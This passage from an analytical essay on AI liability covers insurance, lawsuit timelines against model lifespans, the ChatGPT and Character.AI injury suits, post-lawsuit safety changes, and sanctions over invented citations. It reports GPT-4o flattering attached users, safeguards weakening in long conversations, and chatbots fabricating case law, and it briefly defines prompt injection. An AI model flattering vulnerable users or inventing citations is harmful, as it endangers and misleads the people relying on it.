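Expected damages preserve the incentive effect but not the information effect. This may be acceptable under strict liability, because the developer bears the cost and can work out which precautions are worthwhile. Under negligence, the only theory that clearly applies to AI developers today, the developer has to guess what a court will require.

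This kind of uncertainty can make developers too cautious. In the earlier example with three levels of testing, suppose that after an accident a jury would find basic testing negligent 90% of the time, thorough testing 50% of the time and exhaustive testing 5% of the time. The developer's expected cost, including testing and damages, is then $10 million for basic testing, $7 million for thorough testing and about $6.7 million for exhaustive testing. It chooses exhaustive testing, spending $1.5 million more than it would on thorough testing to prevent $1 million of expected harm, because the extra testing also makes a jury less likely to find it negligent.

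Now suppose victims have trouble proving what went wrong, and the same percentages fall to 30%, 10% and 5%. Basic testing costs the developer $4 million, thorough testing $5.4 million and exhaustive testing about $6.7 million. The developer chooses basic testing, and society bears most of the harm.

The same company could make both mistakes. A developer may be overcautious about conversations on self-harm, where a family can produce the chat logs, and careless about scams whose victims never learn that AI was involved.

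### Insurance as an early signal

Insurance could supply some of the missing guidance, because an insurer has to price a risk before any court has ruled on it. Shavell shows that if an insurer can observe how careful a company is and sets the premium accordingly, the company has the same incentive to be careful as if it paid the damages itself. If the insurer cannot observe care, insurance creates moral hazard: the company takes less care because someone else will pay. Insurers can limit this by leaving part of the loss with the company.

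Insurance also moves the cost of a future liability to the present. To cover the developer with a 40% discount rate and a 20% chance of owing $100 million in five years, an insurer that discounts at 10% would charge about $12.4 million today, before its own costs and profit. A safeguard that halved the risk would immediately save the developer about $6.2 million on its premium, whereas without insurance the developer would value it at only $1.9 million. The safeguard is worth more with insurance because the premium reflects the insurer's lower discount rate. But this developer would pay no more than $3.7 million to be rid of the risk, so it would not buy the policy unless the law required it.

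A developer may learn more from an insurance policy's conditions than from its price. Trout notes that cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, and suggests that AI insurers could require protections against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack an AI system. Damages awards usually lack such specific advice. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results.

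Insurance has a mixed record elsewhere. Trout cites research suggesting that it reduces catastrophic pollution, such as major oil spills, but may sometimes make small, frequent pollution worse. Insurers can also save money by reducing liability instead of harm, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help hide damaging information. Negligence law makes reducing liability more tempting, because a company can avoid payment by persuading a court that it took reasonable care. Negligence law can also discourage a dominant insurer from developing better safety methods, since these might raise the standard that all its customers have to meet.

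Trout thinks the market will not provide useful catastrophe insurance for frontier AI by itself. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harms and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap each claim at far less than a catastrophe would cost. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. They prefer to enter a new market with small policies and wait for claims to come in, which does not work for a disaster that may happen only once. Claims that surface long after the mistake are especially difficult. People exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, sued decades later, too late for higher premiums to change how anyone had handled it.

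Insurers also need fairly stable law to set prices and decide which precautions are worth paying for. AI insurers have almost no case law, which weakens the hope that insurance can make up for slow courts. A statute that made liability clear and strict would help insurers more than a few early verdicts.

Insurers suggested to Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover if the law required developers to buy it. The yearly price would be perhaps 6 to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects that developers would struggle to find a seller for cover much above $500 million.

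Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate. The few companies at the frontier would each have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes, with no exclusions for critical infrastructure or for biological and nuclear harms. They could not insure through their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge the parent company. The government would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would threaten to make the insurance industry form a joint insurer if the companies refused. Members of a mutual have a reason to check on one another because they all pay for one member's carelessness.

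The nuclear industry has a mutual of this kind, but it formed only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, even though American Nuclear Insurers already covered the plants. A legislature would have to act sooner for AI, and the mutual would still have trouble setting premiums. Trout accepts that insurers may be unable to tell which developer has the safer model, and may have to base premiums on cruder facts, such as how widely and in which industries a company deploys its systems. Such premiums could persuade a developer to deploy more slowly, but would not reward it for building a safer model.

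## How long lawsuits take compared with AI models

How long lawsuits take affects how much delay weakens deterrence and whether a ruling still applies to anything people use. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* covers the 355,243 civil cases that federal district courts closed in the year to September 30, 2025. Only 1,462 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, and those took a median of 30.7 months from the complaint.

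In the 30.7 months that the lawsuit lasts, about 19 AI models become the most capable in the world, one after another. But OpenAI kept GPT-4o, the model at issue in the main group of ChatGPT injury cases, in ChatGPT for 21 months, so the lawsuit lasts only about one and a half times as long as the model was available there.

The same delay moderately weakens the incentive effect. In the earlier example of a developer with a 20% chance of owing $100 million, a wait of 30.7 months reduces the deterrent from $20 million to $15.7 million at a discount rate of 10%, or to $8.5 million at 40%.

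### How long federal cases take

The median for all cases closed that year was 15.6 months, but this is a poor guide to how long an ordinary lawsuit takes. The Northern District of Florida alone closed 148,428 of the cases, about 42% of the national total, with a median of 47.7 months. Most of these were probably suits by veterans who blamed 3M's military earplugs for damaging their hearing.

When many people sue over the same product, the federal courts can send their suits to one judge for pretrial work, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. The judge handles their shared questions and prepares a few suits for trial while the rest wait. If the defendant then settles, the court may close tens of thousands of old cases within months, and each one counts separately in the statistics.

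According to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*, the median civil case took 22.5 months in the year to June 2025 and 6.9 months in the year to June 2026. The national median fell roughly to its earlier range of 8 to 10.4 months because Northern Florida had closed most of its backlog.

Mass litigation can make a court look slow by one measure and fast by another. In the Eastern District of Louisiana, the median civil case that closed in the year to June 2026 had taken 84.4 months, about seven years, but the median time to trial was 21.7 months, among the shortest in the country.

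The national trial figure is more reliable, because Northern Florida accounted for only nine of the 1,462 trials. The *Profile* has a similar measure of the time from filing to trial, compiled slightly differently. It has ranged from 33.7 to 35.7 months since 2022, and was 33.7 months in the year to June 2026.

The time a case takes to reach trial varies widely between federal districts. U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* and the matching tables for other circuits give a median of 18.8 months in Eastern Virginia, 29.9 in Northern California, 38.4 in Southern New York and 73.3 in Eastern California. Caseload probably explains part of the difference, since Eastern California received 1,846 new cases per judgeship and Eastern Virginia received 614. *New York Times v. OpenAI*, filed in Southern New York in December 2023, is not especially slow for its court, where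 a case filed that month would reach trial around March 2027 if it took the median time.

These local medians rest on few trials, so they can change quickly. Tata (2026), in *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*, ranks Southern Florida as the fastest district of 2025, at 16.4 months, but the district's median for the year to June 2026 was 21.3 months. A larger limitation is that the main ChatGPT injury suits are in California's state courts, so the federal figures are only a rough guide to how long those suits will take.

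A trial does not create settled precedent, so the estimate should also include an appeal. That typically adds about a year in a federal civil case, which would bring the total to about 43 months, or a little over three and a half years. Some cases take much longer. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in May 2020, won its main ruling in February 2025 and won the appeal in September 2026, more than six years after it sued.

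Most cases end much sooner. Outside Northern Florida, about a quarter of the cases closed without any court action, and most of the others closed before the pretrial stage. U.S. Courts does not separate settlements from dismissals, so the figures can't be used to tell how quickly defendants usually pay. But a developer that expects to settle may have to pay in less than 30 months.

### How long a model stays on top

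Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after OpenAI released it in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024, and was the first of 17 models that took the lead through June 2026. The median leader held the top score for about seven weeks. Of the 17, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

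At about 30.4 days per month, 30.7 months is 934 days, or about 19 stays of 49 days each. Even in Eastern Virginia, a case that took the median time to reach trial would last about 12 stays.

But a change of leader can mean very little. OpenAI's GPT-5 led for 61 days, then lost the lead to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, by less than half a point. Epoch's uncertainty range for each model spans nine points or more. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if it raises the top score by any amount, and notes that several models would have led for longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

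Small steps can still add up to a large change during a lawsuit. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives the first version of that model a score of 128. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released less than two years later, scored 161. A jury deciding what GPT-4o's developers should have done would be considering a much weaker model than those the jurors might use themselves.

### How long a model stays in use

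People keep using a model after another one beats it on benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers after users objected. OpenAI (2026) then announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI's help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, confirms the withdrawal.

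GPT-4o therefore lasted 21 months, and 30.7 divided by 21 is about 1.5. This is a more encouraging figure for the courts than 19, but GPT-4o lasted unusually long. OpenAI's withdrawal dates and the release dates in Epoch's data give these lifespans for five of the models that ChatGPT has retired:

| Model | Released | Left ChatGPT | Lifespan | Lifespans in 30.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months | 1.5 |
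| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | February 2026 | 10 months | 3.1 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | February 2026 | 10 months | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months | 7.9 |

The newer models were retired sooner after release, partly because OpenAI moved from large, infrequent releases to small, frequent ones. In Epoch's data, GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 all came out within nine months of GPT-5. If GPT-5.2 behaves much like GPT-5.1, a ruling about GPT-5.1 would still have some use even though that model was retired after four months.

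OpenAI updated GPT-4o while keeping the name, and Epoch lists a separate version from November 2024. Someone who talked to GPT-4o in its first month may have had a quite different experience from someone who talked to it a year later. A plaintiff has to show how the version they used behaved, and some versions lasted much less than 21 months.

GPT-4o, however, remained in use after it left ChatGPT. OpenAI kept it available through its API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products, so a companion app could have gone on using it. Many Chinese models in Epoch's data have open weights, so anyone can download them and keep running them. Because their developers cannot withdraw every copy, a court might well rule while people were still using the model, but the developer would be unable to fix those copies.

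In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, so the 0.1% who remained at the end could be several hundred thousand people. The Decoder notes that some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for flattering them. If attached users were the most likely to be harmed by its flattery, the risk would have fallen more slowly than the number of users.

### How much time a court really has

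Comparing the length of a lawsuit with a model's whole lifespan makes the courts look faster than they are, because a lawsuit begins some time after the model is released. Someone has to use the model and get hurt, and then they or their family have to find a lawyer.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known example. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, 16-year-old Adam Raine died in April 2025, about 11 months after the release of GPT-4o. His parents sued in late August. GPT-4o then had less than six months left in ChatGPT, so a court would have had to order any changes within that time for them to reach ChatGPT's users. A trial 30.7 months after the filing would take place in March 2028, more than two years after the model left ChatGPT.

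Other families took about as long to sue, or longer. The law firm Edelson, which represents several plaintiffs, filed a case in December 2025 over the killing of Suzanne Adams that August (Edelson, 2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued in October 2024 over her son's death that February.

If harms were spread evenly over a 21-month lifespan, the model would have an average of ten and a half months left when someone was hurt. A family that took four to eight months to sue would leave the court about three to six of those months. A preliminary injunction could come that quickly, but a trial almost never would.

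The right comparison depends on what we want from the court. If we want it to protect people from a particular model, we should measure the model's remaining service life, preferably weighted by how many people still use it and how vulnerable they are. Courts will usually be too late by this measure unless they act before trial.

For dangers that come with new abilities, the time a model spends at the top is a more useful measure. If a new model can break into computer systems that older models could not, a trial about an older model would provide no evidence of this, even if people were still using it. But seven weeks is probably too short a period to use here, because most new top models do not bring a completely new danger.

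Developers can still learn from a case after the model is retired if the fault remains, and it may remain for years. The plaintiffs who asked a California judge to combine the ChatGPT cases complained about sycophancy and human-like mannerisms, but also about persistent memory and round-the-clock availability. The last two are features of ChatGPT as a product, and OpenAI can keep them when it changes the model. The company also said that feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It may have kept the warmth without the dangerous flattery, but we can't tell from its retirement of GPT-4o.

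### The ChatGPT cases

The Raines' case shows how much of a lawsuit can pass before anyone considers the evidence.

| Date | Event | Months after the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue | 0 |
| November 25, 2025 | OpenAI responds | 3 |
| February 3, 2026 | A judge combines 12 cases and pauses them | 5 |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | 6 |
| Early August 2026 | A judge approves the plaintiffs' lead lawyers | 11 |
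| Mid-October 2026 | More people sue, with no trial date reported | 14 |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In its answer, OpenAI argued that the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides had set out their positions in public within three months of the complaint.

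The case then slowed because other people had sued. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven other cases asked to have their suits and the Raines' heard by one judge. California calls this a coordination proceeding, and it works much like multidistrict litigation in the federal courts. Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026) note in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* that the state's Judicial Council assigned a judge in December to decide the request.

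San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy heard arguments on January 30 and granted the request on February 3. By then the group had grown to 12 cases, and he paused all of them until a new judge took over. During the pause, the lawyers still had to discuss outstanding discovery disputes, but they could not file motions over them or keep arguing about whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

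The plaintiffs who wanted coordination had good reasons. They argued that the cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product, and would require the parties to go through terabytes of data. Without coordination, twelve judges would have had to manage much of the same discovery and might have ruled inconsistently. Murphy also named a single appeals court to review the cases, which could help produce a consistent rule. But the Raines, who had sued first, now had to wait for a much larger proceeding to get organized.

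OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten days after the order. Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* describes the cases as centered on claims that GPT-4o was defective, so most of the litigation will be about a model that ChatGPT's users can no longer choose. At least six new models took the lead on Epoch's scores between the Raines' complaint and June 2026.

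Six months after the coordination order, the court was still organizing the plaintiffs' lawyers. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and warned them against "undue disagreement or delay". The court needs this structure because dozens of lawyers cannot all question the same witness, but developers learn nothing about safety from it.

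Bernard and Hendrix reported in October that Tech Justice Law expected its four newest suits to join the proceeding. The state attorneys general have filed in their own courts, so Schulman will not set the schedule for those cases, and one of them could reach trial first.

### *Garcia* ended sooner

The case against Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, was quicker because the parties settled. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that the case was filed on October 22, 2024, in federal court in the Middle District of Florida. In May 2025, seven months later, the judge refused to dismiss it. The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, about 14 and a half months after the filing.

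That is roughly half the 28.6 months that the median case in that district takes to reach trial. The court's refusal to dismiss came even sooner, and it showed other chatbot makers that such claims could survive a first challenge. But the settlement ended the case before a jury could consider what the company should have done differently.

A case can remain open after the parties agree to settle. On February 18, 2026, six weeks after the settlement announcement, Tech Justice Law still listed the case as active. The date of the agreement, where it is public, is therefore better for measuring how quickly defendants respond to lawsuits than the date the court closed the file.

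### What the social media cases suggest about timing

Lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media are probably the best guide to how long the ChatGPT cases will take. They involve similar claims about addictive design, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the firms that asked for the ChatGPT cases to be coordinated, began with social media. In 2022 the courts grouped the California social media suits in Los Angeles and the federal ones in Northern California.

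The first verdicts came in March 2026, in state courts in New Mexico and California, more than three years after the courts grouped the suits. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reported that the first federal bellwether trial would follow on June 15. A bellwether trial is an early trial of one of many similar cases, which helps both sides estimate what the others are worth.

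The next Los Angeles trials did not follow immediately. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* describes a dispute over whether to combine the second and third trials, drawn from thousands of suits. In September the two sides were still arguing about what evidence jurors should hear, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

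Meta settled with state attorneys general in August, before their federal case against the company reached a verdict. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that the judge had mostly refused to decide the case on summary judgment and had scheduled a trial with an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge does not have to follow. The approaching trial date may have done more to bring about the settlement than the previous years of litigation, though the companies had also just lost two trials elsewhere.

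Appeals courts have started to rule too, but so far their rulings offer designers little guidance. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. A company can learn from this ruling that it may not have to pay those districts, but not which features are unsafe for children.

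If the ChatGPT cases take as long after coordination, their first verdict will come in 2029 or later, about three years after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. They could go faster because there are far fewer of them and judges can borrow reasoning from the social media rulings. OpenAI could also settle, as Character Technologies did. But every new plaintiff adds evidence to collect and possibly another dispute about which version of ChatGPT was involved.

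The social media verdicts probably lost less of their usefulness to delay than chatbot verdicts would. Endless scrolling and autoplay video were still familiar features in 2026, so a verdict about them could still affect what companies offered. We do not know how much of the chatbot behavior described in the complaints will remain by 2029.

### What we would need to measure

Existing statistics cannot show how large the gap is for AI cases. U.S. Courts sorts civil cases into categories such as product liability, intellectual property and civil rights, but has no category for AI. A researcher would have to identify the cases individually, in both state and federal courts, and record the date of each harm, complaint, major ruling, settlement, verdict and appeal decision.

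The researcher would also have to include unfinished cases. Suppose ten people sue AI companies in January 2025. Three settle after a year, and the other seven cases will take five years. In 2027, someone who looked only at finished cases would conclude that AI lawsuits take a year. Medical researchers who study how long patients live have the same problem when some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which counts the time each patient has lived so far. The same method could estimate the chance that an AI lawsuit is still open after one, two or three years.

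The researcher would need to know which version of the model the injured person used and how many people were still using it on each later date. Developers have this information but rarely publish it.

The most useful date would be when the fault disappeared from the developer's products. Researchers could look for that date by running conversations like those in a complaint through each later model, ideally before the developer withdraws older models from its API. They would need to test the whole product where possible, because a model may behave differently with ChatGPT's memory and safety filters than it does alone.

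Suppose a verdict on a fault in GPT-4o comes in March 2028. If OpenAI's models stopped showing that fault in October 2025, the verdict comes about two and a half years too late to guide a fix. If the models still show it in 2028, the verdict comes in time for OpenAI to fix them, even though the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT two years earlier.

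## Whether developers change their products before a verdict

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on September 29, 2025, 34 days after Adam Raine's parents sued the company over his death. If their case reached trial at the median federal pace, the trial would begin about 900 days after that launch. Developers can therefore change a product long before a verdict. It is hard to tell whether the lawsuit caused this change, because state officials and reporters were also pressing OpenAI in the same weeks.

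### What changed, and how soon

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later it might give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI promised parental controls and said it was considering a way for users to name a trusted person to contact in a crisis.

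OpenAI's admission that its safeguards weakened in long conversations was probably more useful to other developers than most verdicts would be, because any of them could have immediately started testing its own chatbot for the same problem. But OpenAI gave no figures, such as how many messages it took for the safeguards to weaken.

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company gave itself one month to release the parental controls, and it met that deadline. It also said it would soon route some conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which follow safety rules more consistently.

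Character.AI reacted even faster to its first lawsuit but took over a year to make its largest change. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors on the day Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. It added more features in December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). In October 2025 it announced a ban on open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) estimated that the company would lose about 10% of its 20 million users as a result.

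| Company | Change | Date | Days after first suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Admits the weakness in long chats and promises parental controls | August 26, 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Sets a deadline for the controls | September 2, 2025 | 7 |
| OpenAI | Announces plans to predict users' ages | September 16, 2025 | 21 |
| OpenAI | Launches parental controls | September 29, 2025 | 34 |
| OpenAI | Begins to release Trusted Contact | May 7, 2026 | 254 |
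| Character.AI | Adds protections for minors | October 2024 | 0 or 1 |
| Character.AI | Adds further safety features | December 12, 2024 | 51 |
| Character.AI | Announces the ban for under-18s | October 29, 2025 | 372 |
| Character.AI | Ban takes effect | November 25, 2025 | 399 |

("First suit" means *Raine* for OpenAI and *Garcia* for Character.AI.)

The earliest changes came so soon after the complaints that there is reason to doubt the complaints caused them. No company can design, build and test a safety feature on the day it is sued, so Character.AI must have had its October 2024 features nearly ready or have known that the suit was coming. OpenAI wrote that it had begun building features for families earlier in 2025. It also wrote that it had planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but decided not to wait because of recent cases. If that is accurate,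 the lawsuit may have affected when OpenAI released the controls more than what they contained.

OpenAI had also made some progress before anyone sued, so a lawsuit cannot explain that improvement. It launched GPT-5 earlier that August and reported that the model gave at least 25% fewer undesirable responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

### Who else was putting pressure on them

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry on September 11, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children (FTC, 2025). The inquiry cannot have prompted OpenAI's promise of parental controls, which came more than two weeks earlier, but it may have made it harder for OpenAI to break that promise.

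AI companies were already under other pressure when the Raines sued. The day before, on August 25, the National Association of Attorneys General sent them a letter from 44 attorneys general about chatbots and children. The letter cited recent investigative reporting. California legislators had been considering a law on companion chatbots since January, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025).

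The strongest pressure on OpenAI may have come from its plan to restructure its business, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing because a nonprofit controlled the company. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* notes that they had spent months on this review before they wrote to OpenAI on September 5 about ChatGPT's safety. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acknowledged that OpenAI had an incentive beyond user safety to make changes. An objection from Bonta could have disrupted the restructuring within weeks, whereas the Raines could not expect damages for years, so even a company that heavily discounts the future would take the threat of an objection seriously.

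In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), reached on October 27, Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to continue reducing risks to teenagers and others. OpenAI's promise is one sentence long and mentions no feature or test, so it gives other developers almost no guidance. The agreement also gives Bonta's office quarterly meetings with senior OpenAI staff, where it could ask for more detail.

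The lawsuits and the official pressure were connected, though. The September letter to OpenAI referred to "deeply troubling reports of dangerous interactions" between AI products and users, according to the Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*, and Bonta discussed the Raine suit with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (2025) attributes the state's law to the suicides of several young users. A legislator introduced the bill three months after Garcia sued. The complaints may therefore have affected developers partly by giving officials a detailed, public example to act on.

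The August letter from the 44 attorneys general cited earlier lawsuits over chatbots as well as news reports, though officials might have acted on press reports alone. Unlike a news story, a complaint brings a claim for money and a plaintiff who can demand documents.

Before announcing its ban, Character.AI faced all of these pressures except the review of OpenAI's restructuring. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), enacted on October 13, requires much less than a ban. Companies must have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and, every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The governor vetoed a stricter bill, supported by Bonta, that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. On October 28, two U.S. senators proposed a ban for minors, one day before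 Character.AI announced its own.

The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, seems to have changed his mind about minors quite late. In August 2025 he told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app, Dupré recalls in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*. By then Garcia's complaint was ten months old, and the judge had refused to dismiss it three months earlier. Something that happened in the autumn, perhaps the FTC's inquiry or the growing number of families suing, probably mattered more than Garcia's case.

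### The reasons the companies gave

Neither company publicly credited the lawsuits for its changes. OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without mentioning that one of the families had sued. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) thanked experts, advocacy groups and policymakers, including the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. Dupré points out that the company's announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research.

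These explanations are weak evidence either way. A company defending itself in court has good reason not to write that a lawsuit exposed a fault in its product.

American evidence law gives such companies some protection. In federal court, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or that the product was defective. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not cover strict product liability. The Raines have sued in California on both theories, so their lawyers may be able to tell a jury about OpenAI's later safeguards. OpenAI evidently added the safeguards despite this risk, but the risk may have affected how it described them.

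### Fixing the fault or limiting exposure

Parental controls do not fix safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. They require a parent to invite the teenager to link their accounts and the teenager to accept. The parent can then turn off ChatGPT's memory or set hours when it is unavailable, and OpenAI may send an alert if its reviewers see signs of acute distress. A suicidal 16-year-old who does not want his parents to know can decline the invitation, and OpenAI acknowledged that users can get around the protections if they try.

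The controls could still save lives. Quiet hours might interrupt a conversation before it gets long enough for the safeguards to fail, and an alert could prompt a parent to intervene. These measures reduce how often vulnerable teenagers encounter the fault and limit the harm when they do, but the safeguards can still fail in long conversations.

Routing distressed users to a reasoning model is closer to a repair because it changes the answers they get. It was also supposed to work whichever model the user had chosen, which mattered for subscribers who still preferred GPT-4o. Later lawsuits don't reliably show how well it worked, since a complaint filed in 2026 may concern a conversation from early 2025, before the routing began.

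The age prediction system was another attempt to limit exposure, but it did not rely on parents. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT would treat users as under 18 if their age was uncertain. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Trusted Contact as an optional feature for adults. OpenAI released it more than eight months after first saying that it was exploring such features.

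Character.AI's ban goes much further in limiting exposure. On that platform, a 14-year-old whom the company correctly identifies as a minor cannot have the kind of conversation that Garcia blames for her son's death. Character.AI explained that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which amounts to admitting that its 2024 filters were not enough.

Plaintiffs' lawyers disagreed about how much the ban achieved. Matthew Bergman told Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that he had not seen a company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation. In a statement to Nolan (*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025), Meetali Jain, who represents Garcia, called the ban a "good first step" but said the chatbots still had the features that make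 people emotionally dependent on them, and that adults are vulnerable to these features too. Jain seems right about the design. Banning teenagers was expensive for Character.AI, but making its characters less absorbing could have put off the adults who remained.

### Fast sanctions for invented citations

Courts have responded quickly to filings that cite cases invented by AI, but the problem has continued. In March 2023, lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In June, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two of them. The story became famous almost immediately, and Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the publicity to stop many lawyers from making the same mistake.

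Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such inventions. eDiscovery Today (2025) reported 149 cases in June 2025, two years after *Mata*. By October 10, 2026, the database had grown nearly 15-fold to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

These figures do not show that the sanctions failed to deter anyone. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court dealt with invented material, not every fake citation filed. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake citations, so they probably catch a larger share than before. Charlotin also adds older decisions as they come to light.

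The number of people using AI matters even more. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1% contain an invented case. Two years later they file 200,000, and sanctions have helped cut the rate to 0.2%. The number of briefs with an invented case still rises from 100 to 400.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Someone fighting an eviction without a lawyer may never have heard of *Mata*, and has no law license to lose. Lawyers have much more at stake, and their penalties can be far heavier than in 2023. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

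A researcher could measure deterrence properly by drawing a random sample of briefs from each year since 2022 and checking whether every case they cite exists. Comparing lawyers with people representing themselves would help separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of better AI models, since both groups use the models but lawyers have more to fear from judges. The researcher would also need to estimate how many briefs in each group were written with AI.

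The citation cases are also a limited test of whether courts can guide AI developers, because the courts penalized the people who filed the briefs. OpenAI was not a party in *Mata* and paid nothing. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that even specialist legal research tools that look up real documents before answering produced errors in 17% to 33% of cases. The companies that sell these tools have commercial reasons to improve them, but fining a customer puts much less pressure on a company than fining the company itself would.

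Still, *Mata* shows that a ruling can be fast, clear and famous without reaching everyone who needs to follow it. This should be less of a problem with frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and they employ lawyers to read rulings about their industry.

### Learning from a lawsuit inside an organization

A company's lawyers may read a complaint closely without passing on anything useful to its engineers. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, found that hospitals learn from being sued much better than most police departments do.

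For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people who handle risk, legal claims or quality improvement in American hospitals, and conducted 35 in-depth interviews. Nearly all the hospitals used information from lawsuits in their safety work. They learned from suits about errors that their own reporting systems had missed, and legal discovery added details about how those errors had happened. They could also look at many claims together to find departments or procedures that repeatedly caused problems, and they used closed cases to train staff.

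By contrast, Schwartz had found in *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010) that senior police officials rarely had much useful information about the suits against their own officers. The study used documents and interviews to examine 26 departments. Some did not try to collect the information, and mistakes and faulty computer systems hindered others. A city could pay a large settlement without the police chief learning what the officer had allegedly done. Schwartz later calculated in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers personally paid about 0.02% of what plaintiffs received in civil rights cases.

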